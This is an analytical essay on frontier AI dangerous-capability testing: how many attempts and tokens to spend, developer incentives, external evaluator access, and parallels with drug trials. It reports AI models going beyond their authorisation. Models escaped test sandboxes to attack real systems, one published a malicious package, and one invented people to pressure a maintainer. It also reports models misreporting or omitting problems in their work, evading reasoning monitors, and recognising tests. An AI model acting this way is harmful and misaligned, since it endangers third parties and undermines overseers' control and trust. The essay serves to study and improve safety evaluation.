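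AISI's *Optimal stopping* says that stopping early is most dangerous when success is rare, because the test may be meant to detect even a single success. The program therefore demands more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. That threshold is low for a claim that rules out misuse. The program requires no extra data for a model that succeeds 3% of the time on a task, yet an attacker with 50 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success. AISI suggests running the program first on completed evaluations, then alongside a full evaluation, before letting it stop any evaluation early.

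A cruder rule is to drop a task after several identical results. AISI's *Early Stopping*, part of the documentation for its testing software, mentions this rule and also suggests concentrating on tasks near the limit of what the model can do. The rule is fairly safe after a run of successes but not after a run of failures, since a model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts will fail the first three 73% of the time. For a rule-out claim, testers should shift attempts from tasks the model has solved to those it hasn't.

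All these rules decide how many attempts to make. Testers also have to decide how long each attempt may run.

### How much to spend on each attempt

Irregular has proposed a measure called cost per success, which AISI describes as a way to judge whether an attack makes economic sense:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

With a very small token budget, the model rarely succeeds and the cost per success is high. The cost per success falls as a larger budget lets more attempts succeed, then eventually rises because the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that had already gone wrong. The budget where it is lowest is the most economical for someone who wants the task done. AISI recommends calculating the cost per success at several budgets, since a single badly chosen budget could make an attack look more expensive than it is.

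AISI also suggests that the low point gives the best estimate of capability without overspending, but this is doubtful for a rule-out claim. AISI's illustrative model succeeded 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, and a run with the larger budget cost about $10. If costs are proportional to the budget, a run with the smaller one costs $0.40, and each success costs about $8 with the smaller budget and $33 with the larger. A tester who chose the budget with the lower cost per success would report a success rate of 5%. If the threshold were 20%, the tester would wrongly conclude that the model was below it.

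An attacker might reasonably prefer many cheap attempts, but these don't help with a task that needs a long attempt, as some of AISI's did. A cost of $33, or even $3,300, is hardly an obstacle for someone who wants to break into one particular company.

The measure has two further weaknesses. It is undefined when the model never succeeds, and rule-out claims usually rest on that result. If testers pool easy and hard tasks, the easy ones supply most of the successes and shift the measure's low point towards a small budget. AISI and Irregular avoided the second problem by plotting the measure only for difficult challenges.

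A better way to rule out a danger is to keep raising the budget until further increases no longer let the AI model solve harder tasks. In Bova and colleagues' model, this is when ŷ stops rising. Testers can save resources by giving the larger budgets only to tasks the AI model has not yet solved.

Under this rule, testers may stop too soon if there are large gaps in difficulty between tasks. Suppose a model has solved a task that takes a person four hours, and the next harder task takes 20. If the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to human time, the longer task needs five times the budget. Two doublings would change nothing, and the testers might stop just before the third, which would have been enough. Before they can trust a plateau, they need to include tasks of intermediate length or give credit for partial progress. They also need several attempts at each budget, because one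 lucky or unlucky run can greatly change the length of the hardest task solved.

Where testers don't have the budget to continue until success rates plateau, AISI suggests finding ways to predict the results of long runs from the success curves of shorter ones. Such a forecast would be weaker evidence than a test, but probably better than treating the model's performance at the largest budget tested as its limit.

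### Testing again after an update

In Bova and colleagues' model, testers keep their earlier results when an AI is updated. They already know how it performs up to its old level, so only tests between that level and the new one give new information. If an update raises the true level from 8 to 10 and k is 0.5, those tests have a 63% chance of catching the change.

An update may stop a model from refusing or teach it to use a longer token budget, so that it can do tasks it failed before without any new knowledge. It therefore makes sense to repeat a sample of the old failures, as well as starting near the hardest tasks the previous version could do and working upwards. It is also useful to repeat a sample of old successes, because if the new version fails them, the most likely cause is a fault in the test or deliberate underperformance.

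Testers also have reason to repeat the failed tasks on an unchanged model when somebody publishes a better scaffold, or when computing prices fall enough to make longer attempts cheap. A developer that retests only when it releases a new version will miss the effects of these changes.

### Missed dangers and needless delay

More testing always reduces uncertainty a little, so testers need some reason to stop. One approach is to compare what the next round could prevent with what it would cost. Let q be the chance that the model is over the threshold despite the clean results so far, d the chance that the next round would reveal this, and L the harm that the discovery would prevent. Let C be the full cost of the round, including the delay and the risk of a false alarm. The round is worth running if

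q × d × L > C.

With q = 2% and d = 50%, a round of testing is worthwhile only if the harm is more than 100 times the cost of the round. If that round finds nothing, q falls to about 1%, and another equally good round is worthwhile only if the harm is more than about 200 times the cost.

For a harm such as a biological attack, L is so large that this rule could justify testing for years, but d also falls, because a team that has tried all its ideas is unlikely to find anything by trying them again. When d is close to zero, another round is a waste however large L is, and the money is better spent on a different kind of test, a new team or stronger safeguards.

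Delay can also be harmful. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) describes a programme in which Anthropic gives selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview so they can find and repair security flaws. If a false alarm had kept the model from these companies, those flaws would have stayed open for longer. Still, a developer can usually end a needless delay within weeks but can't undo a serious attack or recall published weights, which is a good reason to accept more false alarms than missed dangers. Releasing a model only to defenders can also avoid some of the delay while testing continues.

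Testers under a deadline may also explain away a warning. Bova and colleagues list this among the barriers to good testing. They recommend writing down in advance what results to expect if the current estimate is right and what results would show that it is too low. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case in which automated monitors flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. The environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

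### When the test itself does damage

Stronger tests are also more dangerous. Testers switch off the filters that block misuse, supply hacking tools, allow long attempts and sometimes fine-tune a model until it no longer refuses. Someone could steal such a model or copy a published scaffold. A rare accident also becomes likely over many thousands of runs. Anthropic notes that cyber evaluations in particular reward a model for persistence and finding ways around obstacles.

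In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* distinguishes this case from others in which the test environment was never properly closed. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), one OpenAI agent entered an outside system because that system held information about the benchmark the agent was trying to solve.

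Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into real systems during exercises built by an outside partner. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left that access open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic eventually counted four incidents, involving seven runs.

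A search of about 141,000 transcripts found six of those runs, or roughly one in 23,500. A small testing programme would probably never see an accident that rare. The search also missed a group of transcripts, one of which contained the fourth incident, so Anthropic widened it to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. SC Media argues that evaluators should record the configuration of every run, so that when they discover a fault months later they can tell which results it affected.

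AISI had a different problem, because it had deliberately given the models internet access so that they would have the tools a capable attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In ten of them, an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. Nine of those ten involved Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

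The exercise was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it appear to the model to have no legitimate solution. AISI thinks this may have encouraged the behaviour, but the model sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. AISI then shut down all the runs within about an hour.

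Anthropic and AISI both suspended some of their testing. Axios reported at the time that Anthropic had halted cyber evaluations that could reach the internet. Reuters reports that Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and its internal ones briefly. It had resumed both by 31 August. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work.

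Anthropic now asks outside cyber evaluators to block internet access from the test environment by default and to check the environment before every evaluation. It also asks them to confirm that each task has a solution, tell the model which systems it may touch, and monitor every run live so that they can stop it. AISI has tightened its control of internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. AISI says in a later analysis of the incident that a test environment has to prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

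Monitors also need testing. When Anthropic replayed its three main incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

These precautions can make a rule-out claim harder to support. A closed environment stops a model from looking up answers, which makes its successes more trustworthy, but it also removes tools that an attacker could download. Anthropic still allows internet access where an evaluation needs it, if the testers can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. A run that a monitor stops is neither a success nor a failure, and testers who count it as a failure may give the lowest scores to the models that are best at getting out of the test environment.

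Testers can also simulate the internet instead of connecting to it. AISI used simulations to test GPT-6 Astra for the kind of attack that Mythos 5 had attempted, and found such attacks more often than in OpenAI's earlier models. Anthropic recreated its own most serious incident in simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

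## When developers test their own models

Developers usually decide how much effort goes into testing their own models, which tasks the tests include and when testing stops. They also earn money if the models pass.

Developers have practical advantages in testing their own models. They have the weights, the training records and the versions of the model without safety training. Their engineers have worked with earlier versions, so they can often get a scaffold running sooner than an outsider. Developers can also start at once, without negotiating access or sending a possibly dangerous model to another organisation.

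A developer can even test a model that is still in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026 the monitoring took 15 minutes to flag an agent that had got around a block on internet access, and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. An outside evaluator who received the finished model a month later could not have caught this incident.

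OpenAI estimates that such monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Developers can also still overlook problems despite their access. OpenAI itself argues, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), that outside assessments "protect against blind spots".

### How interest can enter without a lie

A developer that would rather not find a danger can avoid finding it without falsifying anything. It can stop improving the scaffold as soon as one version runs, choose tasks that leave out what the model does best, or end the test on the launch date even if the results haven't levelled off. It can define its threshold vaguely and decide what it means after seeing the score. If the score is still worrying, it can decide that the model succeeded only because the task contained a hint. It can also publish its overall conclusion without disclosing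 the token budget.

Any of these decisions may be correct and made sincerely. Tasks do contain accidental hints, and every test has to end at some point. But small biases compound. Suppose an impartial tester would have reported a certain set of dangers, and the decisions about effort, tasks, threshold, stopping point, interpretation and publication each remove 10% of those that remain. Only 53% then reach the public, even though no single decision looks unreasonable.

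*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) calls self-evaluation "structurally incapable of ensuring safety" because developers have a commercial interest in releasing their models, their test teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, and they test only periodically while people keep using the models. Only the commercial interest is specific to self-testing. An independent laboratory full of engineers would have the same blind spots and would also test periodically. No tester can ensure safety, so it is more useful to ask how many dangers a developer would miss because of its commercial interest.

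### A model of how hard a developer looks

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how a developer could miss dangers just by weighing its own costs.

Suppose an AI model is dangerous with probability q. If it is, testing effort e finds the danger with probability 1 − exp(−ke), where k measures how productive the effort is. Testing costs c per unit of effort. If the developer finds the danger, it loses L through delay, extra safeguards and lost sales. (In the earlier rule for when to stop testing, L stood for the harm that a discovery prevents.) If the developer misses the danger, it loses H through lawsuits, departing customers and whatever else reaches it. Its expected cost is

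ce + q(1 − exp(−ke))L + q exp(−ke)H.

Each extra unit of effort costs c and turns some misses into discoveries, which saves the developer H − L each time. The expected saving per unit is qk exp(−ke)(H − L). It is largest at the start, when it equals qk(H − L), so a developer for which even this does not exceed c will not test at all. Any other developer tests until the saving has fallen to c, which gives

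e = (1/k) ln(qk(H − L)/c)

and leaves this share of dangers undiscovered:

exp(−ke) = c / (qk(H − L)).

With q = 0.2, k = 1, c = 1, L = 20 and H = 70, the developer misses 10% of dangers. The table changes one number at a time.

| Situation | Effort | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 2.3 | 10% |
| Developer bears the full social harm (H = 1,020) | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| Discovery becomes more costly (L = 50) | 1.4 | 25% |
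| Discovery becomes more costly still (L = 60) | 0.7 | 50% |
| Discovery costs 65 or more | 0 | 100% |
| Better tools double the productivity of testing (k = 2) | 1.5 | 5% |
| Developer wrongly believes that q is 5% | 0.9 | 40% |

Suppose an undetected danger would cause 1,020 units of harm, but only 70 of those would fall on the developer. Three more units of testing would reduce the expected harm from missed dangers from 20.4 to about 1. This testing would cost the developer 3, and the developer declines because most of the benefit would go to other people.

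Competition can have a similar effect by raising L, because a developer loses more from a delay when a rival is about to release a model. The developer always stops testing if L reaches H, because it then gains nothing from the results. With these numbers it stops earlier, at L = 65, because the expected gain no longer exceeds the cost of the test.

Even without greed, a developer that sincerely thinks its model is probably safe will test it less, and so is less likely to learn that its belief is wrong.

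With the starting values, about 2.4% of the models that pass are dangerous. If discovery costs 60, about 11% are. An outsider who sees that a model passed, but not how hard the developer looked, can't tell which figure applies.

The calculation leaves out a lot. It treats a company as a single decision-maker, but many people on safety teams care about harm to strangers and push for more testing than the company's financial interests would justify. It also assumes that a developer acts on whatever it finds, and it leaves out false alarms, which give even a conscientious developer a reason to limit testing.

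*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for regulators in which a provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence. The licence caps the price the provider may charge, based on how its system performs on a sample of test cases. The regulator designs the licences so that a provider that breaks the rules cannot expect to earn back its fee under any of them, while one that follows the rules can expect to profit under at least one. Rule-breakers therefore choose to stay out, even though the regulator never sees inside their systems.

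Singh and colleagues prove that such licences exist only if the set of results that count as rule-breaking is closed and convex. Roughly, this means that a random mixture of two forbidden systems must also be forbidden. Suppose a rule requires 90% safe answers on biology and 90% on cybersecurity. One system scores 100% and 84%, and another scores 84% and 100%, so both break the rule. A provider that sends each request to one of them at random, with equal probability, scores 92% on both and complies, though it has improved neither system. Under any licence, its expected income is the average of what the two systems would earn. If neither system can recover the fee, the mixture can't either, and the licence excludes a compliant provider. If the mixture can recover it, so can at least one of the forbidden systems. The regulator can avoid this problem by also banning the mixtures, but that excludes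 some providers that meet the original rule. Checklists with several separate requirements, which are common in AI policy, tend to have this problem.

The provider in this scheme knows whether it complies and might hide a violation, whereas the developer in the earlier calculation doesn't know and can choose not to find out. A licence could help in that case too, because a developer that risks losing its fee has a reason to test before it applies. But the scheme only works if the regulator's test cases tend to expose rule-breakers, so somebody still has to fund a good test. Singh and colleagues tried the scheme on rules about fairness and reliance on misleading cues, which are much easier to sample than rare, dangerous abilities.

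### What developers have promised and done

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, rates twelve developers on their written commitments. For justifying that their elicitation efforts match those of realistic attackers, OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five developers scored 0%. For how often they commit to testing, Anthropic scored 100% and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%, while seven developers scored 10% or less.

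Thresholds leave more room for discretion. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for stating thresholds in numbers, and most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying an amount. OpenAI and Anthropic also reserved the right to take competitors' practices into account. Anthropic's clause allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them.

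These scores rate what developers promise in documents, and a developer might test far more thoroughly than it promises, or less. A company that scores 0% on a point has made no commitment there that outsiders can hold it to. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

Test set-ups also change from one release to the next. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with a planning tool, and then ran Claude 4 on all 500 without that tool. It averaged results over 5 trials for Opus 4.5 and 25 for Opus 4.6, with reasoning switched on for the later model, and afterwards returned to 5. OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks for several models. Such changes can have innocent causes, such as a computing fault that spoils a few runs shortly before a launch, but they still mean that differences between headline scores partly reflect differences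 in set-up.

A developer wants a high score on a benchmark like this, because customers read it, but a low score is more convenient on a test of dangerous abilities. A reader can therefore do a simple check, without access to the model, by comparing the scaffold, reasoning setting and token budget behind the advertised coding score with those behind the cyber assessment. If the cyber assessment used a much weaker set-up without a good reason, its low score deserves little trust.

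The choice of tasks can reverse a comparison between models. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorisation when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Mint reports that UK AISI's simulations of unauthorised attacks ranked the two models the other way round. Both results may be accurate because the tests differ, but someone who read only OpenAI's announcement could have concluded that the problem was solved.

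In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut testing time from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3. According to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models to check whether they could help with biological weapons, but had reportedly done so only with older, less capable ones. A former employee also said it was bad practice for OpenAI to test checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of a model.

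OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard requires fine-tuning.

The point about automation is reasonable, since doubling the productivity of testing in the calculation above reduces both the effort and the share of missed dangers. A shorter test can therefore be better, but that claim needs evidence. Automation is a weaker answer to the complaint about fine-tuning, because running more prompts faster doesn't replace a different method.

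The record since then is mixed. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article from July 2026, quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that "release cycles have come down greatly". A reorganisation at the time put safety teams under a vice president of research and safety who reports to Chen. Yet a month later OpenAI slowed its training to improve its safeguards. Between 3 September and 17 November, it released at least four models that it had placed at its highest level of cyber risk. Quick releases leave less time for the long attempts and repeated trials needed to rule out a dangerous capability, though they don't prove careless testing, since tests of one version can inform the next.

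Developers and their critics also disagree about whether developers kept their commitments. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes four such disputes recorded by the Midas Project, a group that tracks these policies and is critical of the companies. Each company has responded to the criticism.

The dispute over OpenAI concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as High in cyber capability, one level below Critical. Critics said this classification required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI had not fully put in place. OpenAI answered that the wording of the requirement was ambiguous, and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that can also act on their own over long periods. It also said it has no robust way to measure that ability. If so, OpenAI benefited from the weakness of its test, because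 an ability it could not measure reliably did not trigger the safeguards.

Google had promised to run new evaluations after any material increase in performance. In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said that the mode ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model.

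xAI had set an unusually clear limit and said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said that the limit did not apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%. That may reflect real improvement, but a result so close to a limit is one that outsiders would want to see repeated on fresh questions.

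The dispute over Anthropic is most useful as evidence about incentives. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

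His account matches the calculation above. A promise to pause makes a bad result very damaging to the developer, so a stricter promise gives it a stronger motive not to look for one. Dropping the promise may therefore lead the developer to test more honestly, but a bad result would then have less effect on what it does. A developer can't easily escape this trade-off alone. If every competitor had to pause at the same threshold, a developer that found a bad result would no longer lose the market to a rival, though each would still prefer that someone else made the discovery.

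### When the results went against OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI twice announced test results that were inconvenient for it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model is at this level if, without human involvement, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them. A model is also at this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from a high-level goal alone.

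Before confirming the Critical rating, OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It wrote of "great cost and delays". After more tests, the company confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

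Two days later OpenAI released the model, with stronger protections and limits on access to the most powerful cyber tools. The rating therefore delayed the release by several weeks and required a good deal of engineering work, but didn't prevent it. The rating may also have helped OpenAI, since the launch announcement listed cybersecurity among the fields in which Astra led. And after the attack on Hugging Face, few people would have believed a claim that OpenAI's best models were harmless. This doesn't make the rating insincere, but reporting a dangerous ability hurts a developer less when customers will pay for the same ability.

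The second case had larger consequences for OpenAI. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had improved in that it gave up less often on difficult tasks, but OpenAI evidently found it hard to make a model persistent without also making it overstep.

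OpenAI withheld a finished product because of its own test results, though no outside body required it to. This is good evidence that developers do not run internal tests only to confirm a launch they have already decided on.

The problems OpenAI finds and announces reveal little about how many dangers it misses. A developer that caught only half of its unsafe models would still have a list of discoveries to announce. To estimate how many it missed, somebody has to count the problems that turn up after release or that other testers find in the same models.

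Paying customers would also have noticed the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work loses business, so OpenAI would have borne much of the cost itself and had a commercial reason to make the model safer. A developer's commercial interest is less aligned with safety for a danger such as help with a biological weapon, where most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product.

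Outsiders also can't check what standard the model had to meet. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the original news report did not name them.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading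 monitors that read its reasoning. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) adds that the model was worse at resisting attempts to get around its rules in early tests. OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses and said it was investigating the omissions.

The omissions resemble one of the two faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, though they may have been much milder this time. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests to know whether the new model met the same standard or OpenAI changed the standard. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing omissions that raise this question, since it could have left them out of its report.

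### What drug trials suggest

The effects of companies testing their own products have been measured better in medicine. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that these papers drew on more than 8,000 trials.

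Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50% of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions were 0.83 times as likely to agree with their results (0.70 to 0.98), though only six papers measured this.

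On a standard checklist, the sponsored studies rated about the same as the others for random assignment of patients and reporting of planned outcomes. They rated better for blinding, which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who gets which treatment. Cochrane concludes that the usual checks for bias can't explain the difference. One would expect this if sponsors' interests affected the results through choices that are each defensible, such as which treatment to compare the product with.

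Some of the gap may not reflect bias, because companies probably spend their money on products that already look promising. Other studies also disagree on the size of the effect. In cardiovascular trials, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between company funding and the measured benefit, but 88% of those trials had company funding, which left few to compare them with. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* matched 25 company-sponsored analyses of several treatments with 25 others. All of the sponsored analyses reached favourable conclusions, compared with 80% of the others, although the measured effects differed little where the researchers could compare them. This suggests that sponsors' interests affect, among other things, how researchers interpret their results.

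The figure of 1.27 does not apply to AI developers, because their incentives differ from those of drug companies. A drug company wants its trial to find an effect, and a small or careless trial will probably miss it, so the company has a reason to test well. A developer making a rule-out claim benefits from a careless test, because it wants to find nothing. The closer medical parallel is the search for side effects, but Cochrane had only four papers on that, and the confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to show whether sponsorship matters.

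Drug trials also give outsiders more to check. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 359 of 409 company-sponsored trials had a full protocol available. But 92.1% of the trials that companies funded alone favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80.1% of those with mixed funding. Publishing protocols evidently does not remove this difference, though it lets others look for the cause.

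Cochrane could measure the effect of sponsorship because thousands of trials had different sponsors. There is no similarly large set of AI models that both the developer and someone else have tested for the same danger with the same access. Until there is, nobody can measure how much developers' interests distort their results.

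## Outside evaluators: access, independence and payment

An external evaluator is an organization outside the developer that runs its own tests on the model. It normally earns nothing extra if the model passes, but it usually gets the model later than the developer's own staff, knows less about it and can do less with it. These limits mostly lower the model's score. A low score supports a rule-out claim, which is a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability, so an honest evaluator with poor access can produce the result the developer hoped for.

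In the earlier example of compounding biases, the public heard of only 53% of the dangers that an impartial tester would have reported. Suppose an outside evaluator reports everything it finds but, because of poor access, finds only 40% of those dangers, fewer than the biased developer reported. If the two miss dangers independently of each other, together they report 72%. With access good enough to find 80%, the outsider would raise the combined figure to 91%. The real gain is probably smaller, because both tend to use the same benchmarks and miss the same dangers.

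### What an evaluator needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what they know about it and how long they have. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest assessments take more than 20 working days. Extra time lets evaluators build tasks for the particular model, fix broken tools and rerun tests that gave doubtful results.

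Outside evaluators also need a version of the model without safeguards, or they may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. OpenAI gives biology and cybersecurity evaluators access to versions with and without safeguards.

Evaluators may interpret a result differently if they can see the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its deployment or cause OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, and on their own those answers would have been reassuring. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% in the comparison samples.

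Fine-tuning is harder for outsiders because it takes computing equipment as well as permission. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to estimate the worst that an attacker could do. It asked outside experts to review this work rather than repeat it, because few organisations apart from the major developers could have run the experiments. OpenAI changed its method in response to the reviewers' comments. But reviewers are less likely than people running their own experiments to discover an ability that the original experiment missed.

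Evaluators also need internal information, such as the developer's own results, details of the safeguards, and advice on how to get the best performance from the model. OpenAI now gives evaluators such advice and asks them to run at least one baseline in Codex.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, each covering both the model and information about it, and match them to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The errors in the table follow from the methods each level allows.

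| Level | What evaluators get | Errors it helps to remove | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access (they send queries and read the output, sometimes including the reasoning) and minimal information | Dangers that nobody outside would see before release; refusals that look like inability, if the filters are off | Abilities that prompting doesn't bring out |
| AL2 | Grey-box access (some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word) and substantial information | Random variation in scores; tests aimed at the wrong weaknesses | Abilities that appear only after further training |
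| AL3 | White-box access (all internal values, and fine-tuning) and comprehensive information | Many hidden abilities; company claims that nobody else could check | Tasks that don't resemble the danger; abilities that nobody knows how to bring out |

Grey-box access reduces random variation in results on multiple-choice questions. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities gets the 30% directly from one query. This works much less well for long answers or agent tasks, which have too many possible outputs.

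The access levels don't specify how much time an evaluator gets, which developers can restrict separately. An evaluator with white-box access for three days may do worse than one with black-box access for a month, because fine-tuning and studying a model's internal states both take a lot of preparation.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large improvements and AL3 for step changes in ability, or when the release decision depends on the results. This is a sensible use of scarce effort, but someone must know how large the improvement is before outside testing begins. A developer whose own elicitation was poor may mistake a large improvement for a minor update, and then give outsiders too little access to discover the error.

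### METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR published an unusually clear account of how an outside assessment can depend on what the developer tells the evaluator. METR assessed whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or models OpenAI might develop over the following six months, could speed up AI research more than tenfold, or could obtain resources and keep themselves running while evading shutdown.

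METR ran the model on 170 software tasks with up to 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's largest budget until then. The 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then looked for reasons this estimate might be too low. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised it to about 3 hours 30 minutes, counting cheating as success raised it to about 3 hours 50 minutes, and doing both raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes. Using the Codex scaffold did not help. In a rough comparison, the model's horizon with that scaffold was less than an hour.

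METR projected the growth in OpenAI's time horizons over the next six months, and its pessimistic estimate was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for either danger, and concluded that the risk was low unless progress departed sharply from the trend.

This conclusion also required several assurances from OpenAI:

- OpenAI had not suppressed the relevant abilities, or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
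- The measured abilities matched what OpenAI expected from the amount of training.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically.
- OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

OpenAI also gave METR confidential information relevant to the 20-hour limit. METR wrote that it had not independently verified the assurances and assumed they were true.

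The tests showed what the model could do in METR's set-up, but only OpenAI could say whether its own staff had a much better one. If they had a tool that lengthened the model's time horizon by 50%, and the projection rose in proportion, it would reach about 20 hours, the limit of METR's argument. OpenAI's assurance covered techniques that improved performance "drastically", which might not have included a 50% gain.

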